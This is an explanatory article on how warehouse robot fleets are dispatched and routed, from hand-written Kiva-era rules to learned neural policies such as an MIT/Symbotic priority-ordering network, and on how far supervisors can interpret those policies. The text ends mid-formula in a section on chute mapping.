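# Warehouse robot fleets run by policies people cannot readily interpret, and what that means for oversight

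## What a warehouse fleet has to decide, and the rules people wrote for it

A warehouse robot fleet is a group of mobile robots, directed by shared software, that carry goods around a storage or sorting building. Large buildings have hundreds or thousands of them. The software decides where goods are kept between uses, which robot fetches what, which way each robot drives, and which one waits when two need the same spot. Engineers wrote the early rules for these decisions by hand, and anyone who had the rule and the numbers could work out why a robot went where it did. Some newer software replaces part of these rules with a trained neural network, and nobody can work out the reasons for its decisions in the same way. This change matters most to the fleet's overseers, meaning anyone who must judge, correct or answer for it, such as a floor operator, engineer, safety assessor or regulator.

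### The floor and its robots

The best-known design comes from Kiva Systems, which Mick Mountz founded in 2003. Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz (2008), in *Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses*, described a floor laid out as a grid, with storage in the middle and workstations around the edge. Goods sit on pods, movable shelves about three feet square. A robot drives under a pod, lifts it, carries it to a station, and turns it so that the right face points at the worker, or picker, who stays at the station. The robot then takes the pod to an empty slot. Staples, the office supply company, opened a permanent Kiva installation in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2006 with 30 robots and five stations, and soon ran more than 150 robots there.

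Amazon later bought Kiva, and other companies released their own versions. Merschformann, Lamballais and colleagues (2018) simulated such a warehouse in detail in *Decision Rules for Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems*. In their model, an empty robot can drive underneath stored pods, but a robot carrying a pod has to keep to the aisles, which are one-way to prevent gridlock. Each station has a small waiting area where robots queue with their pods, and at some stations workers refill pods instead of picking from them.

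On sorting floors, robots instead carry single packages from a loading point to one of many drop-off points, often a cell beside a chute. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding*, studied such a floor at Meituan, a large Chinese shopping platform. In their example, a worker loads a dozen eggs onto robot 31, and the software has to pick one of three open orders for eggs, at drop-off points 69, 83 and 142. All the robots return to the same few loading points, so the area around them is often jammed.

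Warehouse systems differ in how much they centralise these decisions. In Kiva's system, a central program called the Job Manager matched orders, pods, robots and stations, and separate software for each robot then planned its path. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a central planner, which has every robot's position and goal, from decentralised control, where each robot acts on what it can sense or hear nearby. Central planning tends to give better paths, but it needs more computation as the fleet grows.

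### Three decisions and three quantities

The software has to make two kinds of decisions, dispatch and routing. Dispatch means deciding which robot does which job and where pods and idle robots should be in the meantime. Routing means deciding each robot's path and which robots give way to others. Researchers often divide these decisions further. Merschformann and colleagues, for example, separate choosing an order, a pod, a slot for the pod's return and a robot from planning the robot's path.

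Every decision involves distance, whether from slot to station, from robot to job, or along a path. Demand frequency is how often an item, pod or drop-off point is called for in a given time. It affects dispatch directly and routing only indirectly, because popular pods and drop-off points draw traffic. Congestion is the time robots lose because other robots are in the way. It is probably the hardest of the three to put in a rule, since it depends on what every other robot is doing. A slot that looks quick to reach for one robot may be a poor choice once twenty others are heading for the same aisle.

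### Storing pods and handing out jobs

*Deterministic Pod Repositioning Problem in Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Krenzler, Xie and Li, 2018) shows four free slots for a pod that has just left one of two stations. Slot A is the closest. Slot B is best if the pod will next return to the same station, and slot C is best if it will go to the other one. Slot D is out of the way, and it is best if nobody will need the pod again, because A, B and C then stay free for busier pods. The distance to each slot isn't enough to decide which is best, because the pod's travel also includes the later trip out, which depends on future demand.

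Kiva's engineers wrote a rule of thumb for choosing where to store each pod. It weighed the time to put the pod away now against the time to fetch it next, which kept pods likely to be needed soon near the stations and slow ones at the back of the room. Wurman and colleagues explained why they did not try to compute the best plan for the whole building. Orders arrive all day for same-day shipping, a large site has tens of thousands of orders and hundreds of thousands of bins, and people at the stations work at unpredictable speeds. The best plan would also depend on how the robots got in one another's way, which changes by the minute, so a plan tuned to all these conditions would be out of date almost at once.

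Demand classes are a tidier version of the same idea. In the study by Merschformann and colleagues, the class rule reserves 10% of the pods for the most frequently ordered items, 20% for the next class, and the rest for everything else. It divides the storage slots similarly, by driving time to a picking station. A pod returning from a station goes to the nearest free slot in its class, so the most frequently ordered items end up near the stations.

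*Active repositioning of storage units in Robotic Mobile Fulfillment Systems* (Merschformann, 2018) used finer scores than three classes. It rated each slot by the shortest driving time to any picking station, including turns. It calculated a "speed" for each pod by multiplying the number of units of each product on the pod by how often customers order that product, then adding the results. A second score counted only the units that open orders could use. The method then matched high-scoring pods to well-placed slots.

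In the largest of four simulated layouts, with no extra trips to re-sort the shelves, the demand-matching rule reached 42.4% of the maximum possible picking rate, as did a rule that kept a reserved zone for busy pods. A cruder rule, which frees robots sooner by dropping each pod in the nearest free slot, reached 46.6%. Re-sorting pods overnight helped the nearest-slot rule further, but re-sorting during working hours mostly did not, even with an additional robot for each station. Merschformann attributed this to more robots crowding the storage area.

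The simplest rule for choosing a robot's next job is to take the nearest one. In the version Merschformann and colleagues tested, a robot working for a station fetches the pod with the shortest estimated driving time to that station, provided the pod holds at least one item the station needs. Under other rules in the same study, the robot fetches the pod that can fill the most open order lines, or the one that serves the latest order. Kiva's rule combined distance with the number of useful products on the pod. Merschformann and colleagues ran all 1,620 combinations of their rules on one simulated warehouse and found that the rule for choosing which customer order a station takes on next had a strong effect on throughput, while the rules for selecting and storing pods did not.

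### Finding paths that do not collide

The standard mathematical form of routing is multi-agent path finding, the problem of finding paths for many robots so that no two collide. The floor is represented as a graph, such as a grid of cells joined to their neighbours. Time is divided into equal steps, and at each step a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. In the one-shot version, each robot has one start and one goal, and a good solution keeps either the total travel time or the last robot's arrival time low. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in every case within a time that stays manageable as the fleet grows.

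*Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) gives the usual list of conflicts between robots' plans. In a vertex conflict, two robots plan to be in the same cell at the same step. In a swapping conflict, which many papers call an edge conflict, they plan to trade places. In a following conflict, a robot enters a cell just as another leaves it, and in a cycle conflict, a ring of robots does this all at once. Everyone forbids vertex and swapping conflicts. Some rules also forbid following, which is harmless if all robots move in perfect time but risky otherwise.

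The robots in the ring are deadlocked if each must wait for the one ahead to clear its cell, because none can move first. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) classifies cycle conflicts as meeting the condition for deadlock, and swapping conflicts as able to lead to it. In livelock, robots keep moving, or keep backing off and trying again, without making progress. A plan can be free of collisions and still lead to deadlock or livelock.

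A warehouse robot that finishes one job gets another, so the planning problem is lifelong rather than one-shot. The measure of success is throughput, the number of jobs the fleet finishes in a given time. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, point out that a choice that saves a few steps now can leave robots badly placed for the next round of goals, and that the damage can spread. A real robot also has to turn before it can drive sideways, and Zhu and colleagues found that methods built for instant turns perform worse in crowded spots once turning takes a step of its own.

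### Planning in priority order

The most common practical method is to plan one robot at a time. With three robots in priority order 1, 2, 3, robot 1 gets its shortest path, as if it were alone on the floor. The planner reserves each cell on that path for the time step when robot 1 will be there. Robot 2 then gets the shortest path that avoids those reservations, and robot 3 gets the shortest path that avoids the reservations for robots 1 and 2. Each robot needs only one search, so the method is fast even for big fleets.

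*Prioritised Planning* (Morag, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method can also fail, using three robots on a tiny map. Robot 2's goal is a cell that the other two have to drive through. If robot 2 plans first, it parks there for good and blocks them both. If the robots plan in the order 1, 2, 3, robot 2 has to step aside for robot 1 and come back. It can do this by several paths, which are equally good for robot 2 because each takes five steps. One path leads to a total of 13 steps for the three robots. Another delays robot 3 by a step, making the total 14. On a third, robot 2 steps aside into the cell where robot 3 is standing, and robot 3 can't get out in time, so the planner finds no solution.

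*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) shows that planning in a priority order can miss solutions that exist. On some floors, however, any order works. These "well-formed" floors have a route between every two stopping places that does not cross another stopping place, so a parked robot never traps another. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses* (Li, Tinka and colleagues, 2020), written partly at Amazon Robotics, gives a pod-storage map that is well-formed and a sorting map that is not. The Meituan floor is not well-formed either.

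The result then depends on the order in which the robots plan. Three robots can be ordered in six ways and ten in 3,628,800, so engineers wrote rules for choosing an order instead of trying them all. The classic rule, which van den Berg and Overmars proposed in 2005, gives the highest priority to the robot with the longest path, because it will probably finish last and so should have the clearest run. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) collected the alternatives in *Learning a Priority Ordering for Prioritized Planning in Multi-Agent Path Finding*. One puts the shortest path first. Another starts with the robot that has the fewest routes open to it. Under a third, if one robot's path crosses another's starting cell, the robot starting there plans first so that it can move out of the way. The planner can also order the robots at random and reshuffle them whenever it fails.

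Zhang and colleagues found that none of these rules is best everywhere, and that the gaps between them can be large. *Decoupling Geometric Planning and Execution in Scalable Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 robots on a cramped map of small rooms. The classic longest-path-first rule produced plans totaling 117,995 steps, 18% more than the 99,923 steps from planning the robots with the fewest path conflicts first. *Pivot-and-Station Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2026) still uses the well-known longest-first, shortest-first, random and conflict-count orders.

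Some written rules don't use a priority order. Zhu and colleagues divided the Meituan floor into loops, each passing one loading point, and had robots circulate in a fixed direction whatever their goals. Another rule lets a robot leave its loop early, and a final rule checks that the resulting moves are safe. The system works a bit like a set of roundabouts, and a new employee could learn it by watching the robots for ten minutes.

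### Replanning over a rolling window

Planning a path all the way to its end is mostly wasted effort when new jobs arrive every few seconds. Li and colleagues therefore plan over a rolling window. The planner removes collisions only for the next *w* steps and replans every *h* steps, with *h* no larger than *w*. If *w* is 20 and *h* is 5, the robots get paths that are free of collisions for 20 steps, drive the first 5, and then get new paths from their current positions. Beyond step 20, the planner assumes each robot takes the shortest route, which at least keeps it heading the right way. A robot that might run out of work before the next replanning gets another goal in advance.

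In their simulations, a short window gave about the same throughput as planning whole journeys and used far less computing. The method handled up to 1,000 robots on a map where they filled 38.9% of the empty cells.

Zheng and colleagues combined the window with priority planning. Each time it replans, their basic version tries several random priority orders. It scores each order by the length of the resulting paths, with a heavy penalty for every robot left without a path, and keeps the best. If some robots still have no path, a repair step goes through the robots' intended moves and inserts waits until there are no collisions. The repair guarantees only that robots won't collide within the window. A ring of robots, each due to move into the next one's cell, may stay stuck in place or shuffle in livelock. Zheng and colleagues saw little of this in their tests, but the method doesn't rule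 it out.

### Policies, written and learned

All the rules so far are policies. A policy is a rule, written or learned, that turns the current state of the warehouse into a decision. These policies are also readable, meaning a trained person can follow the rule and apply it by hand to a given case.

A policy can also be stored as a neural network, a very large formula with many thousands or millions of adjustable numbers whose values come from training rather than from an engineer. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error. A computer runs the policy in a simulated warehouse, and a scoring formula turns the outcome into a numerical reward, which might be higher when more jobs are done and lower when robots get stuck. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that decisions that led to more reward become more likely. After enough rounds, the network may well make good decisions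 about, for example, which robot should plan first, even though nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

An invented example shows what a readable policy offers. A station has two storage slots, one 5 cells away and the other 20. Pickers call for pod X six times an hour and for pod Y once. Each call requires a round trip, which is 10 cells of driving from the near slot and 40 from the far one. The hourly total is 6 × 10 + 1 × 40 = 100 cells if X is in the near slot, compared with 1 × 10 + 6 × 40 = 250 if Y is there. X therefore belongs near the station, which is where any class rule would put it.

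The choice of slot also affects congestion. The near slot lies on a busy corner, and each visit to it delays other robots by some amount, measured in cell-times (the time a robot takes to cross one cell). Visits to the far slot do not delay other robots. In the near slot, the busier pod would cause this delay six times an hour and the quieter pod once.

| Delay per visit to the near slot | Hourly cost with X near | Hourly cost with Y near |
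|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 |
| 10 | 160 | 260 |
| 30 | 280 | 280 |
| 40 | 340 | 290 |

At a delay of 30 the two layouts tie at 280, and above 30 the popular pod should go to the back. Moving a pod from the far slot to the near one saves 30 cells of driving per visit, so the move helps exactly when the delay per visit is less than 30. That threshold would be the same if pickers called for X twelve times an hour, but the amount saved or lost by moving it would be larger.

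A supervisor who finds pod X at the back of the room can therefore check whether it belongs there by timing how long a visit to the near slot delays the other robots. If those delays add up to less than 30 cell-times, the pod is in the wrong place.

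## How a learned routing policy decides who goes first

In the routing system that Zheng and colleagues built at MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse-automation company, a neural network ranks the robots by priority every five time steps. Ordinary software then plans their paths in that order. The network never steers a robot directly, but a robot near the top of the order usually gets a clear run, while one near the bottom may have to wait, take a detour or back out of an aisle.

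Under the longest-path-first rule, a person can work out which of two robots should plan first by counting the cells in each robot's path. The network computes its order through millions of multiplications and additions, and a person could check every one without learning why it put robot 12 ahead of robot 30.

### Earlier attempts to learn the order

Learned priority orders were interpretable at first. The method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2022 describes each robot with 26 numerical features that people chose, including the distance from its start to its goal, how many other robots start on one of its shortest paths, and how many conflicts it would have if every robot took its shortest path. The software rescales each feature to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a learned weight, and adds up the results. In the basic version, the robot with the highest total plans first. To find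 the weights, Zhang and colleagues ran the planner many times on each practice problem, with a different order each time, and fitted the weights to the orders that gave the least total travel. An engineer can compare the 26 weighted values for two robots to see which features put one ahead of the other, though this is tedious.

In *Attention-based Priority Learning for Limited Time Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024), Yang, Fan and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which they trained by reinforcement learning on one-shot problems. They still gave it some hand-designed inputs, such as whether a robot parked at its goal would cut off the cells around it. The network picks a robot, the planner computes that robot's path, and the network takes that path into account when picking the next robot. The reward falls with every new collision and rises when the whole plan is collision-free.

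Zheng and colleagues moved to the lifelong problem and dropped the hand-made descriptions. Their network works from the robots' paths alone.

### The input, and a vector for every cell

At each planning step, software computes every robot's shortest path from its current cell through the goals in its queue, as if no other robot were on the floor. Each path is a list of cell numbers, such as 412, 413, 414, 454. These lists are the network's only input. They do not include what a robot is carrying, how long it has been waiting or when a customer's order is due. Shelves and walls affect the input only because the paths go around them.

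A cell number means little by itself, since cell 413 might be in a quiet corner or a jammed cross-aisle. The network therefore replaces each cell number with a vector, here a list of 32 numbers, from a table covering every cell a robot can drive on. Training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the network. A map with 800 such cells needs 25,600 numbers in the table, none of them labeled. The vector for a cell at a bottleneck may well come to reflect its location there, but nobody reserved a particular entry for that information.

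The network then adds a fixed pattern of numbers to each vector, depending on the cell's position in the path. Cell 413 gets a different pattern when it comes third in a path than when it comes thirtieth. Position represents time, because a robot that isn't delayed enters one new cell at each step.

Because the table is tied to positions on one map, the trained network works only on maps of the same width and height. On such maps, it can run with more or fewer robots, or with rearranged aisles, without retraining.

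### Attention along paths and between robots

The next stage is attention, which mixes each vector in a list with the others in proportions that depend on their contents. The network multiplies each vector by learned tables of numbers to produce three new ones, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for cell 5 on a path of 30 cells, the network gives every cell a score by multiplying cell 5's query by that cell's key, number by number, and adding up the products. A formula called softmax turns the 30 scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the 30 values then goes into the new vector for cell 5. If cell 22 is a tight corner and training has given it a large weight, the new vector carries information about that corner.

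The network does this separately along each robot's path. It then applies the same operation between robots, one path position at a time. The vectors for every robot's tenth cell form one list, and those for every robot's eleventh cell form another. Suppose robots 12 and 30 would both reach cell 413 in nine steps. Their vectors for that step are both in the tenth-cell list, and both started out as the vector for cell 413, so the network has the information to detect the coming conflict. With 100 robots, the network computes 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights for each list.

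Each attention operation runs in four parallel parts, with 8 of the 32 numbers in each, so there are four sets of weights. The network applies attention along the paths and then between robots, and repeats this sequence once. It then keeps only the vector for each robot's current cell, which by this point includes information from the rest of that robot's path and from the other robots' paths. The next stage receives only these vectors, each made up of 32 numbers.

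### Picking the robots one at a time

The decoder, the part of the network that builds the order, picks one robot at a time. For each pick, it combines an average of the whole fleet's vectors with the vector of the last robot picked, or with a learned stand-in for the first pick. Another round of attention uses this combination to score each robot. The software excludes robots already in the order, softmax converts the remaining scores into probabilities, and the decoder draws the next robot at random according to those probabilities.

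Suppose, with invented numbers, that robots A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. Robot A has a 67% chance of planning first, B has 24% and C has 9%. If the decoder draws A, it then computes new scores for B and C, which can be quite different because the calculation now includes A's vector. If B gets 0.5 and C gets 1.5, C has a 73% chance of going next, although it was the least likely to go first. The order A, C, B then has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%.

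A robot's chance of being picked next depends on which robot the decoder picked just before, so an engineer can't look up a fixed score for each robot, as they could in Zhang and colleagues' basic method. The decoder can also give different orders on two draws from the same floor with every robot in the same place.

With 100 robots, the decoder makes 100 picks to set their order. It finishes this ordering before the planner computes any paths, unlike in the system of Yang and colleagues.

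### Choosing among candidate orders

In most of the tests, the network drew five priority orders at each planning step, out of roughly 10^158 possible with 100 robots. The planner computed paths under each one, and the software scored the five orders the same way the basic version scores random orders. The score, where lower is better, was the average path length plus, for each robot left without a path, a penalty of 100 divided by the number of robots in the fleet.

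If one order gives 100 robots an average path of 45 steps and leaves none without a path, it scores 45. If another gives an average of 43 steps but leaves three robots without a path, it scores 43 + 3 = 46. The software uses the first order because its score is lower. This part of the system is readable, since an engineer can recompute both scores and confirm the choice. But the check covers only the five orders that the network happened to draw, and it doesn't show why the network drew those five.

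If some robots still have no path after the usual repair, the fleet drives the first 5 steps of a 20-step plan and the cycle starts again.

In a timing test with 100 robots on a Symbotic-style layout, Zheng and colleagues found that the network took 32 milliseconds to generate an order and the planner took 46 milliseconds to evaluate one. Because a graphics processor can generate many orders at once, generating 200 candidates still took just over 32 milliseconds. Evaluating them took about 9 seconds because the program evaluated them one at a time.

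### The reward

Nobody gave the network examples of good orders to copy. Training relied on this reward:

R = −(1/N) × Σ (d + 1000c + 1000s)

N is the number of robots, and Σ means adding up the bracket over all of them. For each robot, *d* is the average distance from its position to the goals in its queue, counted in cells along rows and columns and ignoring shelves in between. The term *c* is 1 if the robot is stalled, meaning that it plans to wait at each of the next five steps, and 0 otherwise. The term *s* is 1 if the planner found no path for the robot under the chosen order, and 0 otherwise. All three terms count against the fleet, so the reward is never above zero, and the policy is trained to bring it as close to zero as possible.

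In a fleet of 100 robots with a mean remaining distance of 40 cells, the distances add up to 4,000. Three of the robots are stalled, which adds 3,000, and the planner found no path for one, which adds 1,000. Dividing the total by 100 and making the result negative gives R = −(40 + 30 + 10) = −80.

One stalled robot thus lowers the reward as much as 1,000 cells of travel. If the three stalled robots got moving and nothing else changed, the reward would rise from −80 to −50. Reducing distance alone would produce the same gain only if the fleet's mean remaining distance fell from 40 cells to 10.

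Zheng and colleagues set the figure of 1,000 by experiment, to put the two penalties on a scale comparable to the fleet's total distance, and they note that a larger map would need larger weights. The figure does not estimate what a stalled robot costs a warehouse. The reward is used only during training, so changing the trade-off between stalls and distance would require training the network again. However, an engineer can change the penalty of 100, which is used to choose among candidate orders, from one planning step to the next.

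The formula also leaves out throughput, which the system is meant to raise. Finishing a job adds nothing directly to the reward and can even lower it, because a robot one cell short of its only goal has a *d* of 1, and once it arrives it may get a new goal 60 cells away. Zheng and colleagues prefer *d* to the planned path length because it measures the progress a robot has actually made. It does so over a few steps, but it is a weaker signal over a long run. A robot that makes one 40-cell trip after another has about 20 cells left on average, whether each trip takes 40 steps or 80, as long as the delays are spread evenly along the way. Much of the pressure to keep traffic moving therefore probably comes from the two penalties. The gap between reward and throughput is less worrying than it would be if the network steered the robots itself, because the network can only reorder them, and the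 planner still directs each one toward its goal.

Training counts future rewards as well as the present one, but each further step ahead reduces their value by 1%. A stall 69 steps from now matters half as much as one now. A priority order that makes a few robots wait can be worth choosing if it prevents a jam later.

### Training

Zheng and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The simulated fleet runs for 800 time steps, or 160 rounds of planning. In training, the network draws only one order per round, to save time. A second network estimates how much reward the fleet will collect from a given position onwards. The method makes an order more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than estimated, and less likely if it leads to less. A limit on the size of each change keeps a few lucky runs from distorting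 the policy. They made 4,000 such updates and ran fresh simulations before every third update.

The researchers trained a separate network for each fleet size (80, 100 and 120 robots) on each of two layouts. They used a workstation with a single graphics processor, and the longest run, for 120 robots, took about four days. They picked settings such as the learning rate after five trials instead of a thorough search, so better settings may exist.

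One layout is the 33-by-46-cell pod-storage map that Li and colleagues used, cut to half its size to crowd the robots more. Obstacles fill 15.3% of it. The other layout has the general shape of a Symbotic warehouse but not its exact dimensions. Obstacles fill 56.6% of that map, and small cross-aisles form bottlenecks between the storage aisles and the open deck where robots travel.

### Changing the weights and removing parts

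Zheng and colleagues tested how much the two penalties mattered by retraining the network with different weights, using 120 robots on the Symbotic-style layout. They kept the no-path weight at 1,000 and tried values of 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for the congestion weight, which applies to stalled robots. Throughput was lowest with no congestion penalty and highest at 1,000, and raising the weight to 10,000 brought no further gain. Varying the no-path weight instead produced the same pattern with larger differences. The penalties clearly help on a crowded floor, which fits the suspicion that distance alone is a weak guide. The exact weight of 1,000 cells per robot seems to matter much less, since a weight ten times higher did about as well.

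Throughput also depended on the penalty used to choose among candidate orders. With 100 robots and ten candidates per step, throughput rose on both layouts as Zheng and colleagues raised this penalty from 0 to 100. The test required no retraining.

The researchers also retrained the network with parts removed or replaced, again using 120 robots. When they removed one kind of attention, they replaced it with simple layers that process each vector separately.

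| Change to the network | Amazon-style layout | Symbotic-style layout |
|---|---|---|
| No attention along each path | Slower early learning, slightly lower throughput | Much lower throughput |
| No attention between robots | Slightly lower throughput | Lower throughput, but a smaller loss |
| Earlier design that keeps attention along each path but relates robots to one another only within a small neighbourhood | Lower throughput | Never learned a competitive policy |

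In the narrow aisles, attention along a robot's own path mattered more than attention between robots. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the need to detect conflicts far ahead when aisles are tight. Another likely reason is that the decoder still compares the robots with one another, even when the earlier stage does not.

In a further test with 80 robots, the researchers trained a version that counted only the immediate reward. It learned faster than the full system but ended with lower throughput. Some of the network's skill therefore lies in ranking robots in ways that improve throughput several rounds later. This makes a single decision harder to judge when it happens, because a supervisor who watches a robot give way can't yet see the jam that the wait is supposed to prevent.

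These tests show which parts and penalties throughput depends on, but not what the parts compute. An engineer who knows that attention along the path is important on the Symbotic-style layout still can't say which cells affected the decision to send robot 12 ahead of robot 30.

### Demand enters only through the jobs

The reward has terms for distance, stalled robots and robots without a path, but none for how popular an item is or how soon an order is due. The network couldn't account for either anyway, because its input consists only of paths.

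The simulated jobs had no popular items either. On the Amazon-style layout, a robot with an empty queue got a random goal that was neither its current location nor another robot's goal. On the Symbotic-style layout, the type of the next stop depended on where the robot had just been and whether it was loaded. For instance, a robot leaving an inbound station went to a randomly chosen storage aisle.

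Demand can therefore affect this policy only through the jobs that other software gives the robots. If customers suddenly want one product and twenty robots get goals in the same aisle, twenty paths in the network's input will run through that aisle. The network can respond to the crowding but not to its cause. Because the network was trained on random jobs, its cell vectors may also reflect where traffic tends to build up when every aisle is equally busy. In a real building with a few very busy aisles, traffic would usually build up in other places.

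Zheng and colleagues did not test skewed demand. Their closest test used four rearranged versions of the Symbotic-style layout, including one that swapped the inbound and outbound stations, which reversed the main flow of traffic. Without retraining, the network's priority orderings still gave higher throughput than random orderings on all four. This is encouraging, but the jobs in those tests were also random.

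### From simulation to a real floor

All of these results come from simulation. According to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, the researchers wrote their own simulator because industrial ones were too inefficient for the problem. Its robots move in perfect sync and turn instantly. Zhu and colleagues' findings on turning suggest that leaving out turning time matters in crowded spots. Zheng and colleagues leave random delays and incomplete information about the floor to future work.

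MIT News describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment". Symbotic helped fund the research and employs two of the five authors, but neither the paper nor the article reports a trial in a working warehouse. The largest fleet in training had 120 robots. The researchers want to reach thousands, which they expect will require a planner that can evaluate many candidate orders in parallel.

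Zheng and colleagues also want the network to help assign jobs, because which robot gets each job affects congestion. The decoder would then pick pairs, such as robot 12 with job 7, instead of robots alone. Software would remove any pair that broke a rule, for example by giving one job to two robots. They suggest a reward for this version that combines throughput with lateness, so finished jobs and due times would count directly in training.

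## How learned dispatch takes in demand and predicts traffic

Dispatch software assigns jobs, so it deals with demand more directly than the priority network from MIT and Symbotic does. A learned dispatch policy can pick up demand from the jobs currently waiting, from order patterns in its training data, or from a written rule that ranks pods by popularity. An engineer can print the number of waiting jobs next to the decision it affected, but can't do the same with a pattern learned in training, because it is stored somewhere among the network's many parameters.

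### Spreading free robots over the floor

*GRAND* (Gaber, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispatch system of the same name. A neural network sets the share of free robots (those that can still accept a new job) that each part of the floor should have. Ordinary optimisation software then works out which robot goes where and which job it takes.

The software first divides the floor into regions. It places a seed at every aisle intersection and every station on the edge of the floor, then assigns each cell to the region of the seed that is the shortest drive from it. This typically produces less than a tenth as many regions as cells.

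For each region, the network receives the number of robots, free robots, jobs and unassigned jobs, the share of empty cells, and an estimate of how many robots will soon arrive and leave. It also receives codes for the region's position and the time. For pairs of regions, it receives the driving distance, how crowded the route is, and how many unassigned jobs in one region are closest to free robots in the other. People chose these measures of distance, congestion and demand, and can read them.

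The network uses attention to mix this information between regions, much as the priority network does between robots. It then produces one positive number per region, and the software divides each number by the total to get the target shares. With four regions and outputs of 4, 4, 6 and 6, the shares are 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. In training, the software tries out alternatives by drawing shares at random around these values. In use, it takes the average, so the same situation always produces the same target.

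The next stage moves robots toward the target with as little driving as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten robots are free.

| Region | Free robots now | Target share | Target number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 20% | 2 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 20% | 2 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 30% | 3 | +2 |
| D | 2 | 30% | 3 | +1 |

The drive from A is 10 cells to C and 4 to D, and from B it is 5 cells to C and 6 to D. If B's spare robot goes to D and both of A's go to C, the total is 6 + 10 + 10 = 26 cells. If B's robot goes to C and A sends one robot to each, the total is 5 + 10 + 4 = 19 cells, so the software chooses the second plan.

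The last stage matches individual robots to jobs, region by region, again keeping total distance low. Two robots have to leave region A, so the software adds two stand-in jobs to A's list, one at the seed of C and one at the seed of D, and must assign a robot to each. In C, the software uses stand-in robots to reserve real jobs for the robots on their way. A robot that arrives without a reserved job waits in the region for one.

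A supervisor who asks why robot 7 left region A for region C can retrace most of the decision. They can see from the flow calculation that 19 cells beat 26, and from the matching that robot 7 had a short trip. They can't retrace why the network set a 30% target for region C, but the target's meaning is plain, so it is easier to question than a priority order. A supervisor who knows that the station in region C has just closed can tell that it doesn't need three robots. A person or a written rule could also replace the network's target, because the later stages would accept shares from any source.

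Gaber and colleagues tested several such replacements with 200 robots on a map of 975 tiles. The robots could not switch jobs once they had one.

| How the software set the shares | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| Learned network | 17,916 |
| Equal shares | 16,433 |
| In proportion to unassigned jobs | 14,910 |
| At random | 14,281 |

The rule of sending robots where the jobs are did only slightly better than chance. Robots under that rule averaged 101 seconds between a job's first and second stops, compared with 84 under the learned shares, so crowding probably explains much of the loss.

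When robots could switch jobs, the network also assigned them to more distant jobs to reduce congestion. Its robots took 24 seconds on average to reach their first stop, compared with about 10 under a method that minimised total distance across the whole floor, but they then took 71 seconds to reach the second stop instead of 91. The system finished up to 10% more jobs than the dispatcher that won a 2024 robot-coordination competition.

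The reward helps explain this behaviour. Unlike the priority network's reward, it counts finished jobs directly, and it adds a smaller bonus for assigned jobs that are nearly finished. In one version, a robot *t* steps from its goal adds 1/(1 + *t*), which is 1/2 at one step and 1/10 at nine. The reward has no term for an item's popularity or an order's due time.

The simulator also drew new jobs evenly from the whole floor and kept the number of open jobs constant. Gaber and colleagues included the time code partly to capture periodic demand, but the tests had no busy hours for the network to learn. Their results therefore show that the network responds to the current backlog, but not whether it could prepare for a Monday-morning rush. The proportional rule's poor result also may not hold on a floor where a few aisles get most of the orders.

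### Returning pods to storage

Demand over a longer period matters when the software chooses a slot for a returning pod. Xie and Li (2025), in *Solving the Pod Repositioning Problem with Deep Reinforced Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, start with a plan that gives every returning pod a slot. In each round, the software erases a stretch of the plan, refills it by a written rule, and keeps the new version if it needs less driving. It sometimes keeps a worse version so the search doesn't get stuck.

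A network trained by reinforcement learning runs this search. It decides how much of the plan to erase, whether to erase a random stretch or the worst-scoring one, and which of four rules to use for refilling it. It does not pick slots itself. Its inputs describe the search's progress, such as the plan's current score and which rules have worked well recently. They include nothing about pods or orders.

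The written rules account for demand frequency instead. A demand-class rule gives pods in the busiest class the best-scoring available slot, those in the middle class the second-best and those in the slowest class the third-best. Another rule places some pods in order of how often and how soon stations need them. Demand also affects a plan's score, because the software has the time of each pod's next departure from storage in advance.

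Xie and Li trained the network for about an hour on a toy problem with 10 pods and 10 slots, then tested it with 441 pods, 504 slots and about 20,000 returns. Its plans cost 59.9% as much as random placement, compared with 65.2% for the same kind of search without the network and 91.0% for always using the nearest free slot. Most of the saving therefore came from the search and its written rules, and the network added about five percentage points.

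An engineer can recompute the cost of the finished plan and log which rule placed each pod, so not knowing why the network chose one rule over another in round 600 seems a minor loss. A harder problem is that a working warehouse rarely knows its next 20,000 pod movements. The cost also leaves out congestion, so a plan is not penalized for the delays caused by crowding all the popular pods around one busy corner. Xie and Li cite earlier simulations in which Rimélé and colleagues trained a network to learn the storage policy itself under uncertain demand. It would be much harder to work out why such a system chose a particular slot.

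### Assigning destinations to chutes

On a sorting floor, each chute serves one destination at a time, and a busy destination needs several chutes. If a package's destination has no chute with room, the robot takes the package to a recirculation chute, which sends it back to be sorted again.

Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, trained a policy at Amazon Robotics to hand out chutes as they become free. Every five minutes, a network estimates how good it would be for each destination to get anywhere from zero to ten more chutes. It works from three numbers per destination: how many of its packages have recirculated so far, how many chutes it has, and how many are available. The reward for each destination is

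r = −(packages in recirculation) − 2 × (new chutes)

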